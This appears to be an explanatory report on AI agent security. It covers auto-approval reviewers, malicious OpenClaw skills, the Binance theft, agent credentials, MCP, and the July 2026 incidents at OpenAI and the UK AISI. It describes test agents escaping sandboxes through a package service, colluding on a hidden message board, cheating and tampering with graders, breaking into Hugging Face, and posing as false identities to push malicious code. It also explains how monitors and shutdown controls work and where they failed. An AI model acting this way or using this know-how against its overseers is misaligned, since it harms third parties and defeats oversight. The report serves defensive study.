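Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, so the reviewer still checks those commands. OpenAI advises developers who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox instead of setting the reviewer to approve more, for example by adding one folder that the agent often needs or allowing a particular test command.

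Some developers make the opposite mistake and rely on written rules that nothing enforces. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers can write rules like "do not touch production". *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules of this kind and whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce each of them. A written rule can fail in the same way as Lemkin's code freeze, but Claude Code's deny rules block the tools they name in every mode, including bypass.

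Auto mode became the default mode for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A repository's own settings can't turn on auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't loosen the controls on the agent working on it. In Codex, the user is still the default reviewer, and Auto-review is optional.

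Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keener users switched first.

Auto mode is clearly an improvement for the many developers who had turned prompts off or stopped reading them. But it is a poor substitute for a sandbox, and under Anthropic's default, developers rely on the reviewer alone unless they add one. Codex's approach is better for work near anything valuable, because routine commands run in the sandbox and the reviewer checks only the exceptions. Neither approach helps much if the agent has a token that can delete the company's data and permission to contact the service that accepts that token.

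That leaves a small number of actions for people to decide. Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to production, and developers can make Claude Code ask before every push or pull request. Making prompts rarer won't be enough, since the paid testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. OpenAI suggests showing reviewers the effect of an action, what it changes and where any data will go. A developer might approve a line of code containing a volume's ID, but would be more likely to stop at a message saying that the code will delete the production database and its backups.

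## Agents that hold their owner's credentials: OpenClaw and the Binance theft

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. It connects to an outside model, such as Claude or GPT, and can work with the user's email, calendar, files and online accounts. Users give it their credentials on purpose, whereas the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token by chance in a file unrelated to its task.

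The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 and later called it Clawdbot. After Anthropic complained about the name, he changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. By early March the project had 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What a hijacked OpenClaw could reach

Adversa AI, a security company, warns that OpenClaw runs with all the privileges of the person who started it. The agent needs to run commands, read and write files, and hold the tokens that log it in to other services. It often runs unattended, so nobody may be watching when it does something harmful. It also meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

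OpenClaw also kept credentials in ordinary text files, so a thief could copy them with common password-stealing malware, without having to fool the model.

The agent could also cause trouble without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms built for agents. He later found that, without being asked, it had created a profile for him on the dating site MoltMatch and was screening possible matches. A rule requiring the agent to ask before opening an account in its owner's name would have prevented this and been easy to state in advance.

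An installation is exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet. Adversa AI reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, saw the number of exposed installations grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026), a post on a security blog, cites 135,000 exposed installations in February and 63,070 live ones in March. These counts may have used different methods, so the number may not have fallen. They also don't measure how many installations attackers entered. But few owners need their personal agent to accept connections from the whole internet, so most would lose very little by closing that route.

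### Malicious skills

Users extend OpenClaw with *skills*, which are folders of instructions for a particular task and may include code. Anyone can publish skills in a directory called ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Koi examined 2,857 of them in February 2026 and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most of the malicious skills looked like useful tools, such as a video summariser. All but six included instructions for users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

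Other scans found lower rates. The security company Snyk found malicious code in 76 of about 4,000 skills, or 1.9%, according to the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs (2026). CyberDesserts puts the share at roughly one in twelve after the directory had grown past 13,700 skills. Even the lowest rate is high for software that has access to someone's email. A user who installed ten skills at random would have about a 17% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Snyk's rate, and about 72% at Koi's. Users don't choose at random, though, and widely used skills may be safer.

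ClawHub did little to keep out malicious skills. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. According to Immersive Labs, the directory's only moderation was to hide a skill after three users had reported it. One account published at least 314 malicious skills. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed that publisher down, even if ClawHub couldn't recognise malware.

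Ordinary software directories have the same problem, but malicious skills are harder to defend against because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Defences against prompt injection try to stop the agent from obeying outside text, but when a user installs a skill, its author's text becomes part of the agent's trusted instructions. Malicious skills would also be hard to filter out, because many honest skills tell the agent to download and run something.

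Cisco's security researchers tested one skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. *ClawdPwned*, an academic study of malicious skills, lists other possible harms, including theft of credit card numbers and large-scale manipulation of social media. A sandbox could stop a skill from copying the owner's files, but it wouldn't stop the agent from posting through an account it is allowed to use.

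Reviewing the directory would help, but it wouldn't cover every skill. Immersive Labs points out that a user can sometimes install one just by asking OpenClaw to read and follow a file, which can come from anywhere.

### OpenClaw 2.0

Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing a product based on it.

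The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026. It is easier to install and lets several people share a session. The Register's review harshly criticized its security. The new version has a store for passwords and keys but doesn't encrypt them on disk. It has a sandbox for untrusted code, but users have to turn it on. The controls for shared sessions don't limit access to files or the network.

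These defaults are a mistake because easier installation attracts people who are less able to change them. One of the project's maintainers had warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line shouldn't run OpenClaw. VentureBeat suggested that companies might prefer NanoClaw, an alternative that runs its agents in containers that isolate them from the rest of the machine.

An owner who still wants to use OpenClaw can reduce the danger by giving it separate accounts. For example, the owner could set up a mailbox for the agent and forward only the messages it should handle. A malicious skill could then read those messages but not the rest of the owner's mail.

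### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its first findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises them.

In September, a software engineer whom Binance calls Engineer B went through a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used this computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the computers of Engineers A and C, who worked on the company's wallets. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, the attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to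 deploy a container and ran the script that started the theft.

The AI tool therefore helped the attackers get from one computer to two others. Binance has not said what the tool was for, what it could access or whose identity it used. It is unclear whether the attackers manipulated a model or merely used a service that was open to Engineer B. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the findings don't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That may mean the old controls were too loose, but a company would probably rebuild any tool that attackers had used.

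The token worked from another engineer's computer and gave enough access to put the attackers' program into the wallet system. Tying the token to Engineer A's computer would have helped only a little, because the attackers controlled that computer too. Even requiring two wallet engineers to approve each deployment might have failed, since the attackers had compromised two. An hourly cap on how much the wallets could send would have been more robust, provided that nobody could change it by deploying a container.

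Binance detected the theft too late to prevent it but early enough to reduce the loss. An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to suspend withdrawals. The thieves were still moving money nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the findings. About $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

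### Was the tool the only novelty?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the attackers used familiar methods and the new element was the victim's use of AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He believes this is the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

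Segal is right about the other steps, which security teams have known about for years. The tool may be less novel than he suggests. If it could run commands on engineers' computers, it gave the attackers much the same power as the remote-administration software that companies already use, and the model inside it may have made no difference. If the attackers persuaded a model to do something its makers had tried to prevent, Segal's point is much stronger. Binance has not published enough to settle this. Either way, Engineer B's access to the tool should not have given anyone control of a colleague's computer.

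Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack", which is true of the interview assignment if the virtual machine holds no company credentials. It is less practical for the poisoned package manager that Engineer A downloaded in June, because developers want a package manager on the computer they use every day.

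Segal also points out that an employee who runs malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet about it. Companies could say in advance that they won't punish anyone for reporting this. He has no evidence that anyone at Binance delayed reporting, but the promise is easy to make and could give a security team days of extra warning.

### A valid credential and an authorised action

The attackers' container accessed Binance's wallet system with a real engineer's credentials. Credentials show that someone has given the holder access, but not that anyone wanted this particular action.

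Suppose a clerk had asked the invoice agent described earlier only to pay forty approved invoices. The agent could try to renew a subscription without being asked, and the payment would pass every technical check.

OpenAI recommends creating a *task token* when the clerk makes the request. The token records who made the request, which running agent received it and what the request is for. The agent then exchanges the token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each of which works for one service and one kind of action. Here, each credential could name one of the forty invoices. The renewal isn't on the list, so the agent can't get a credential for it and has to ask for new permission.

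This works well because a list of invoices is precise. If the clerk had asked the agent to "keep the invoices moving", somebody would have to decide whether that included the subscription, and the token could be no more precise than that decision. The reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex had the same difficulty with requests that didn't say whose files to delete.

### Identity and authority at each handover

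An agent that uses its owner's login looks like its owner in the records. If the agent has its own identity, investigators can tell the two apart, and a security team can block the agent without locking out the owner. OpenAI recommends that the records also identify the agent's software, where it is running and what task it is doing.

But a separate identity can make things worse if the agent gets broad rights along with it. An intern who can't open the payroll files might ask an agent that can. This is the confused deputy again, and the remedy is to allow only what both of them may do. If the intern may read the calendar and the staff directory, and the agent may read the staff directory and payroll, then together they may read

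{calendar, directory} ∩ {directory, payroll} = {directory}.

The same principle applies when one agent passes work to another. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, follows a request from a person to an application, then to an agent, the program that runs it, a tool and finally the system that the tool acts on. Authority should shrink or stay the same at every step. If *A*₀ is what the person has delegated and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are what each later component receives, then

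*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

For example, the invoice agent might ask a helper to extract the amounts from forty PDF files. The helper only needs permission to read those files. If it has no other permissions, a malicious instruction in one of the files could make it report a wrong amount but couldn't make it pay anyone. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, by contrast, an attacker who took over a minor tool got all of the agent's permissions.

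Each of the controls that these cases call for leaves some danger behind.

| Control | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent signs in as itself, on behalf of a named person | It can misuse whatever its own account allows |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Each credential expires soon and works for only one service | An attacker who controls the machine may be able to request another |
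| Secrets outside the context | A separate program adds the password or token after checking the request | The agent can still request a harmful action that the check permits |
| Authority that narrows | Each helper gets only part of what the agent above it may do | The helper can do harm within that part |
| Review of tools and add-ons | Someone checks each one, and checks it again when it changes | The reviewer may miss something |

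Short-lived credentials would have helped OpenClaw's owners, because any tokens a thief copied from their files would soon have expired. They would probably have helped Binance less, because the attackers controlled Engineer A's computer and could have requested new tokens if that computer was able to.

Cancelling an agent's access also has to take effect in every system the agent can reach. OpenAI advises that suspending an agent should stop new credentials from being issued to it, end its current tasks and sessions, and notify the systems it uses. Makhana Mornings suggests a drill in which a company revokes an account and checks whether access ends everywhere.

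OpenAI recommends a bill of materials for tools and add-ons, which lists the software behind each agent. When researchers find a malicious skill, a company with such lists can quickly look up which of its agents use it. Reviewers also need to know which version they approved.

A company can divide these jobs among different people. If a provider runs the agent, the provider protects the credentials it stores, and the customer decides what the agent may access. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has to do nearly all of this alone.

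### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and service, so connecting ten applications to twenty services could require 200 connectors. With MCP, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30.

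A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. The server sends the agent's software a list of its tools, with a description of each one and the inputs it needs. The model chooses which tools to call, and the server runs them. A malicious server can put hostile instructions in the tool descriptions as well as in the results the tools return, so adding a server carries much the same risk as installing a skill.

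For servers on other machines, MCP bases authorisation on OAuth, the system behind the pages where you allow an app to see your calendar. The user approves the connection, and the agent's software gets a token instead of the user's password. The protocol's June 2025 revision requires the software to specify which server each token is for. Servers must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass the tokens they receive on to other services. These rules stop a malicious server from using a token it receives to get into the user's other accounts.

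A November 2025 revision made it easier to start with narrow access. The agent might connect to a calendar with read-only permission, and the server can request more when the user wants to move a meeting.

These rules limit a token to one service and some of its functions, but not to one task, so a token that lets an agent move one meeting lets it move any meeting. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and the token rules don't cover servers that communicate directly with the agent's software on the same machine. Those servers are supposed to take their credentials from the machine's own settings, so a person who runs an agent and its tools on a laptop may get little of this protection.

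### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are working on different parts of the problem. Bhushan, who designs such systems for companies, surveys several of them:

- **NIST**, in an analysis published on 27 August 2026, favours short-lived credentials that only one named service will accept. It also points to transaction tokens, an emerging format that carries the details of the original request along the chain.
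- **OWASP**, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has an Agent Control Standard. It defines points in an agent's software where a company can insert its own checks while the agent is running.
- **The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN** gives the software that enforces a rule a common way to ask another program for a decision.
- **The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)**, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE on how running programs prove their identity to each other.

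OpenAI cites an IETF draft on authentication and authorisation for AI agents, but notes that it is a work in progress by individuals and not an IETF standard. Governments have begun to recommend the same measures anyway. Makhana Mornings reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, advised separate identities and limited privileges for agents on 15 October, two weeks before the Binance theft.

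Bhushan says that companies still have to connect these pieces themselves. The aim is a record that lets the last system in the chain check who authorised an action and how that authority reached the agent. That record would have stopped the invoice agent's renewal, as long as the clerk's request was specific.

Such a record would have been much less useful against the Binance attackers. They were using real engineers' computers and credentials, so even a perfect record might have traced the deployment back to Engineer A and shown nothing wrong. For actions as serious as a change to the wallet system, the engineer would have to confirm the exact change on a separate device that the attackers didn't control.

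## When containment and monitoring fail: the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

Hugging Face's responders were fighting intruders in July 2026 when commercial models refused to help. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Later that month, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In both cases, the agents were trying to solve cybersecurity exercises. No attacker had hijacked them, and nobody had asked them to target Hugging Face or the open-source project.

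Both incidents happened during internal tests with the usual safeguards reduced. The testers had switched off the filters that block dangerous security work to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's agents also ran without the standing instructions and reviewer model used in its products, and most of the activity came from a prototype that the company never intended to release. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would behave this way.

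The July incidents still matter for deployed agents because companies use the same controls that failed here. When a filter misses something or an agent ignores its instructions, a company depends on its sandbox, network rules, security monitoring and on-call staff. The incidents tested all of these against capable agents that kept trying for days.

### The shared package service

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with a command line and programming tools but no direct connection to the internet.

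Agents often need to install packages, so OpenAI let the containers use Artifactory, a commercial product it ran on its own machines. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the containers. Some research jobs could also read web pages through a second service, which applied centrally set rules about what they could visit.

This is a sensible design, and a company might set up a coding agent the same way. But the package service needs the internet access that the container lacks. If an agent can make the service fetch something other than a package, the container is no longer isolated. An agent may therefore be able to reach anything its permitted services can reach, and a network rule that covers only the container won't block that access.

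Many jobs also shared one login to Artifactory, and agents found they could use it to leave files there. This let separate runs exchange messages without exploiting a flaw.

### Ten weeks of signals

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July.

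| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents left one another messages in Artifactory, and some reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
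| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and removed the shared login from new jobs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
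| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link. It told the public the next day |

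The agents went to Hugging Face because they guessed it might host the answers to their exercises. They found login credentials that some of its users had exposed on the public internet and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

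In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats.

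### Prevention: one flaw fixed, the route left open

Some of the preventive controls worked. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the rules had to allow.

The repair of 5 and 6 July had the same weakness. Responders blocked the flaw they had found and limited the kinds of requests agents could make, but agents could still reach Artifactory, a complicated service with internet access. They found another unknown flaw in it almost as soon as the tests resumed. Fixing the first flaw was necessary, but it would have been enough only if there were no others. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment.

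The separation between runs also failed, which made the other failures much worse. The earlier calculation of repeated attempts assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but here any agent could start with what others had already learned. For example, when one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it posted them on the message board for the rest. A company that runs many agents at once should therefore treat any place where they can all write as a connection between them, even if it is meant for packages or temporary files.

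Control of the service also gave the agents far too much access. On 19 July, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in, they took control of the cluster that Artifactory ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents disabled any sensors, but a monitoring tool is much less dependable if the system it monitors can obtain its credentials.

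### Detection: alarms that nobody connected

OpenAI's monitoring produced several alerts before the break-in, so a lack of alerts doesn't explain the failure. An internal team saw the messages in May, responders traced the network scanning to the same service in June, and in early July they found a full administrator-level compromise. Yet the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

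Each signal had a fairly innocent explanation. An agent in a cybersecurity test is supposed to attack something, so an alert about network scanning can look like the test working as planned. The service outage looked at first like a reliability problem. Someone with all three reports would have seen agents repeatedly leaving their assigned tasks and helping one another do it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken and had already replaced two of them. OpenAI found the same two among its agents' files. Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in their records. The two companies connected this evidence on the day OpenAI called about the credentials, so exchanging technical details earlier might have saved several days.

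### Response: the decision to let the test continue

The most damaging decision was probably to let the run continue on 27 June. Responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff did not think this required them to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping one test run for a few days would have caused very little disruption compared with what followed.

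The response on 19 July was better but still slow given how quickly agents act. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs more than five hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine running Artifactory's container and created a new administrator account. One agent also solved its exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

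Stopping the model everywhere took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using the prototype's model family, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. An emergency stop is incomplete if nobody has a full list of where the model is running, and a research organisation may be running many experimental versions at once.

### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

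Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, the prototype had sometimes earned rewards for getting round a restriction. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

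A deployed agent can face the same conditions outside a cybersecurity test. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was looking for another way to finish its task after a credential didn't work. Clearer tasks and an easy way for an agent to report that it is stuck would help, but a developer can't always know in advance that a task is impossible, so the sandbox has to contain the agent even when it gets stuck.

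### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

After the incident, OpenAI tried out several of the safeguards that the tests had lacked. Its production filters would have flagged the agents' work as high-risk, though leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of a test of hacking ability. The other results are more relevant to customers:

- **Standing instructions and harness.** With the production versions of both, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. OpenAI's report credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.
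- **Auto-review.** Codex's reviewer model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- **Reasoning monitor.** The system that OpenAI now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The first result is impressive, but the instructions don't replace containment. Suppose they reduced the share of agents that would try to compromise outside systems from 10% to 0.1%. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one would still try is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If that agent succeeded and could post its method where the others would find it, they would have less to discover for themselves. OpenAI also calls the experiments behind the first two results preliminary.

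Auto-review would have had a good chance of catching an agent that tried to take over a machine, but it might not have flagged an agent that used a valid login to leave a note in a permitted service.

The result for the reasoning monitor needs the most caution, because OpenAI had improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident. The monitor should therefore recognise the same behaviour a second time, but this gives customers less evidence that it would catch the next incident, which may look different. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not do so in June.

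### Monitoring what a model writes before it acts

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a task before they act or answer. A second model can check this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models often stated their intentions openly in it, even writing "Let's hack" when they planned to cheat. In later tests, OpenAI found that a monitor that could read the chain of thought did far better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

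The method suited this incident particularly well because some agents tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and said so explicitly in their reasoning. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the records that its graders and monitors received. Before July, however, OpenAI had mostly reserved such monitoring for coding agents inside the company and the training runs it thought riskiest. It did not monitor the reasoning in every test where a model had tools, so much of the evidence was in text that no monitor was checking.

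Making fuller use of that text is risky because a model penalised in training for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. Developers therefore have to use the monitor to stop and investigate a run, and be very careful about training the model on the monitor's findings. Even without such training, a newer model's reasoning may reveal less, as OpenAI has already found with GPT-6 Astra.

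OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a monitor that works as a cascade, like Anthropic's weapons filter. When a probe flags something, AI systems that use more compute examine the model's actions and their order as well as its reasoning. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), an alert passed through four automated layers before reaching a person, and OpenAI was testing those layers with simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents. The simulated attacks are a better guide to the monitor's value than a replay of the July incidents, provided that its designers haven't tuned it on the same attacks.

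An agent that works for hours can do harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable, so the order of its actions matters. In another internal case, OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish its work on GitHub, where earlier models had given up. A control that judges each command separately might classify that hour as ordinary errors and retries, while a monitor that reads the entire session can detect what the agent is trying to do.

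The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The weapons filter around Claude added roughly 1%, but it only has to recognise one kind of forbidden exchange. OpenAI told The Register that it won't charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. Paying for 20% more computing seems reasonable for agents that can attack other companies' systems, but a business whose agent only drafts meeting notes could spend the money better elsewhere.

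### Layered isolation and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's first change was to stop relying on any single barrier. Its technical report describes running untrusted code in virtual-machine sandboxes, with independent network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Other controls are meant to prevent a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

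The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a test. In June, on-call staff had let the test continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. But the rule also means that every alarm staff can't explain in half an hour interrupts research, so if there are many alarms, people will be tempted to dismiss them too easily. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

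These measures delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In August, a significant number of its other research jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment.

They were also not enough. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. The package service and the DNS filter both exist because an isolated computer still needs some network services, and each exception to its isolation is a possible way out.

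### An offline environment and a halt within 35 seconds

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a more radical approach, an offline environment for training and testing the company's frontier models. It reports that OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. All three types of weakness had contributed to the July incident. The results suggest that more weaknesses remain.

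Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

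A central system called Control Room carries out the stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how this works:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped.
2. Control Room marks the job as ended.
3. When the job next asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
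4. It refuses the request, so the agent can't decide on another step.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission and may not detect a change immediately. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it. This is the right default for an emergency stop, since an agent could otherwise remove the control by causing an outage, but it also means that a fault in Control Room can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

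Shortening the 35-second halt further matters less than shortening the time before it. The 17,600 actions at Hugging Face averaged about five a minute. At that rate, agents would take about three actions during the longest halt and about 290 in the hour that OpenAI allows for sending an alert and for staff to respond. An automatic stop removes most of that hour, but it suits only violations that software can identify reliably, such as an internet connection from a job that should have none.

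Halting the agents also doesn't undo what they have already done. In July they had installed programs on Hugging Face's machines, stored stolen files on outside services and shared working credentials. Even after blocking all further output from the model, responders would still have had to warn the affected companies, replace the credentials and delete the programs. A company that deploys agents needs a list of the outside accounts its agents use and the people to call at each provider, because it can't clean up another company's systems alone.

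Control Room covers research at OpenAI. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public products, and a customer that runs an agent on its own servers needs its own way to stop the agent and cancel its access.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's agents had permission to use the internet because they needed to download tools and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In July the institute was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, which separated them from the institute's other systems.

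In ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond their task on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The comparison between the models is weak because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

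In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

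The activity began on 25 July, but nobody at AISI noticed until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

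The response was good, but the alarm came late. The monitoring checked for suspicious traffic in general, not for whether the agents were staying within their exercise. An agent that had tried the same thing without Tor might have continued for longer. OpenAI's alerts in June and July had also come from conventional security tools. These tools are well worth having, but they tend to react to technical traces, so they can miss misconduct that leaves hardly any, such as a polite message to a software maintainer.

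AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to contact real people. These reasons don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did this even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI can't be sure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

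### Broken containment and permission that was too broad

OpenAI's agents broke through the controls that enforced its ban on internet access, so a stricter written policy would have made no difference. At AISI, the sandbox held and no agent tried to escape from it. The agents there could do harm because AISI had let them contact almost anyone, and a stronger sandbox would not have changed that.

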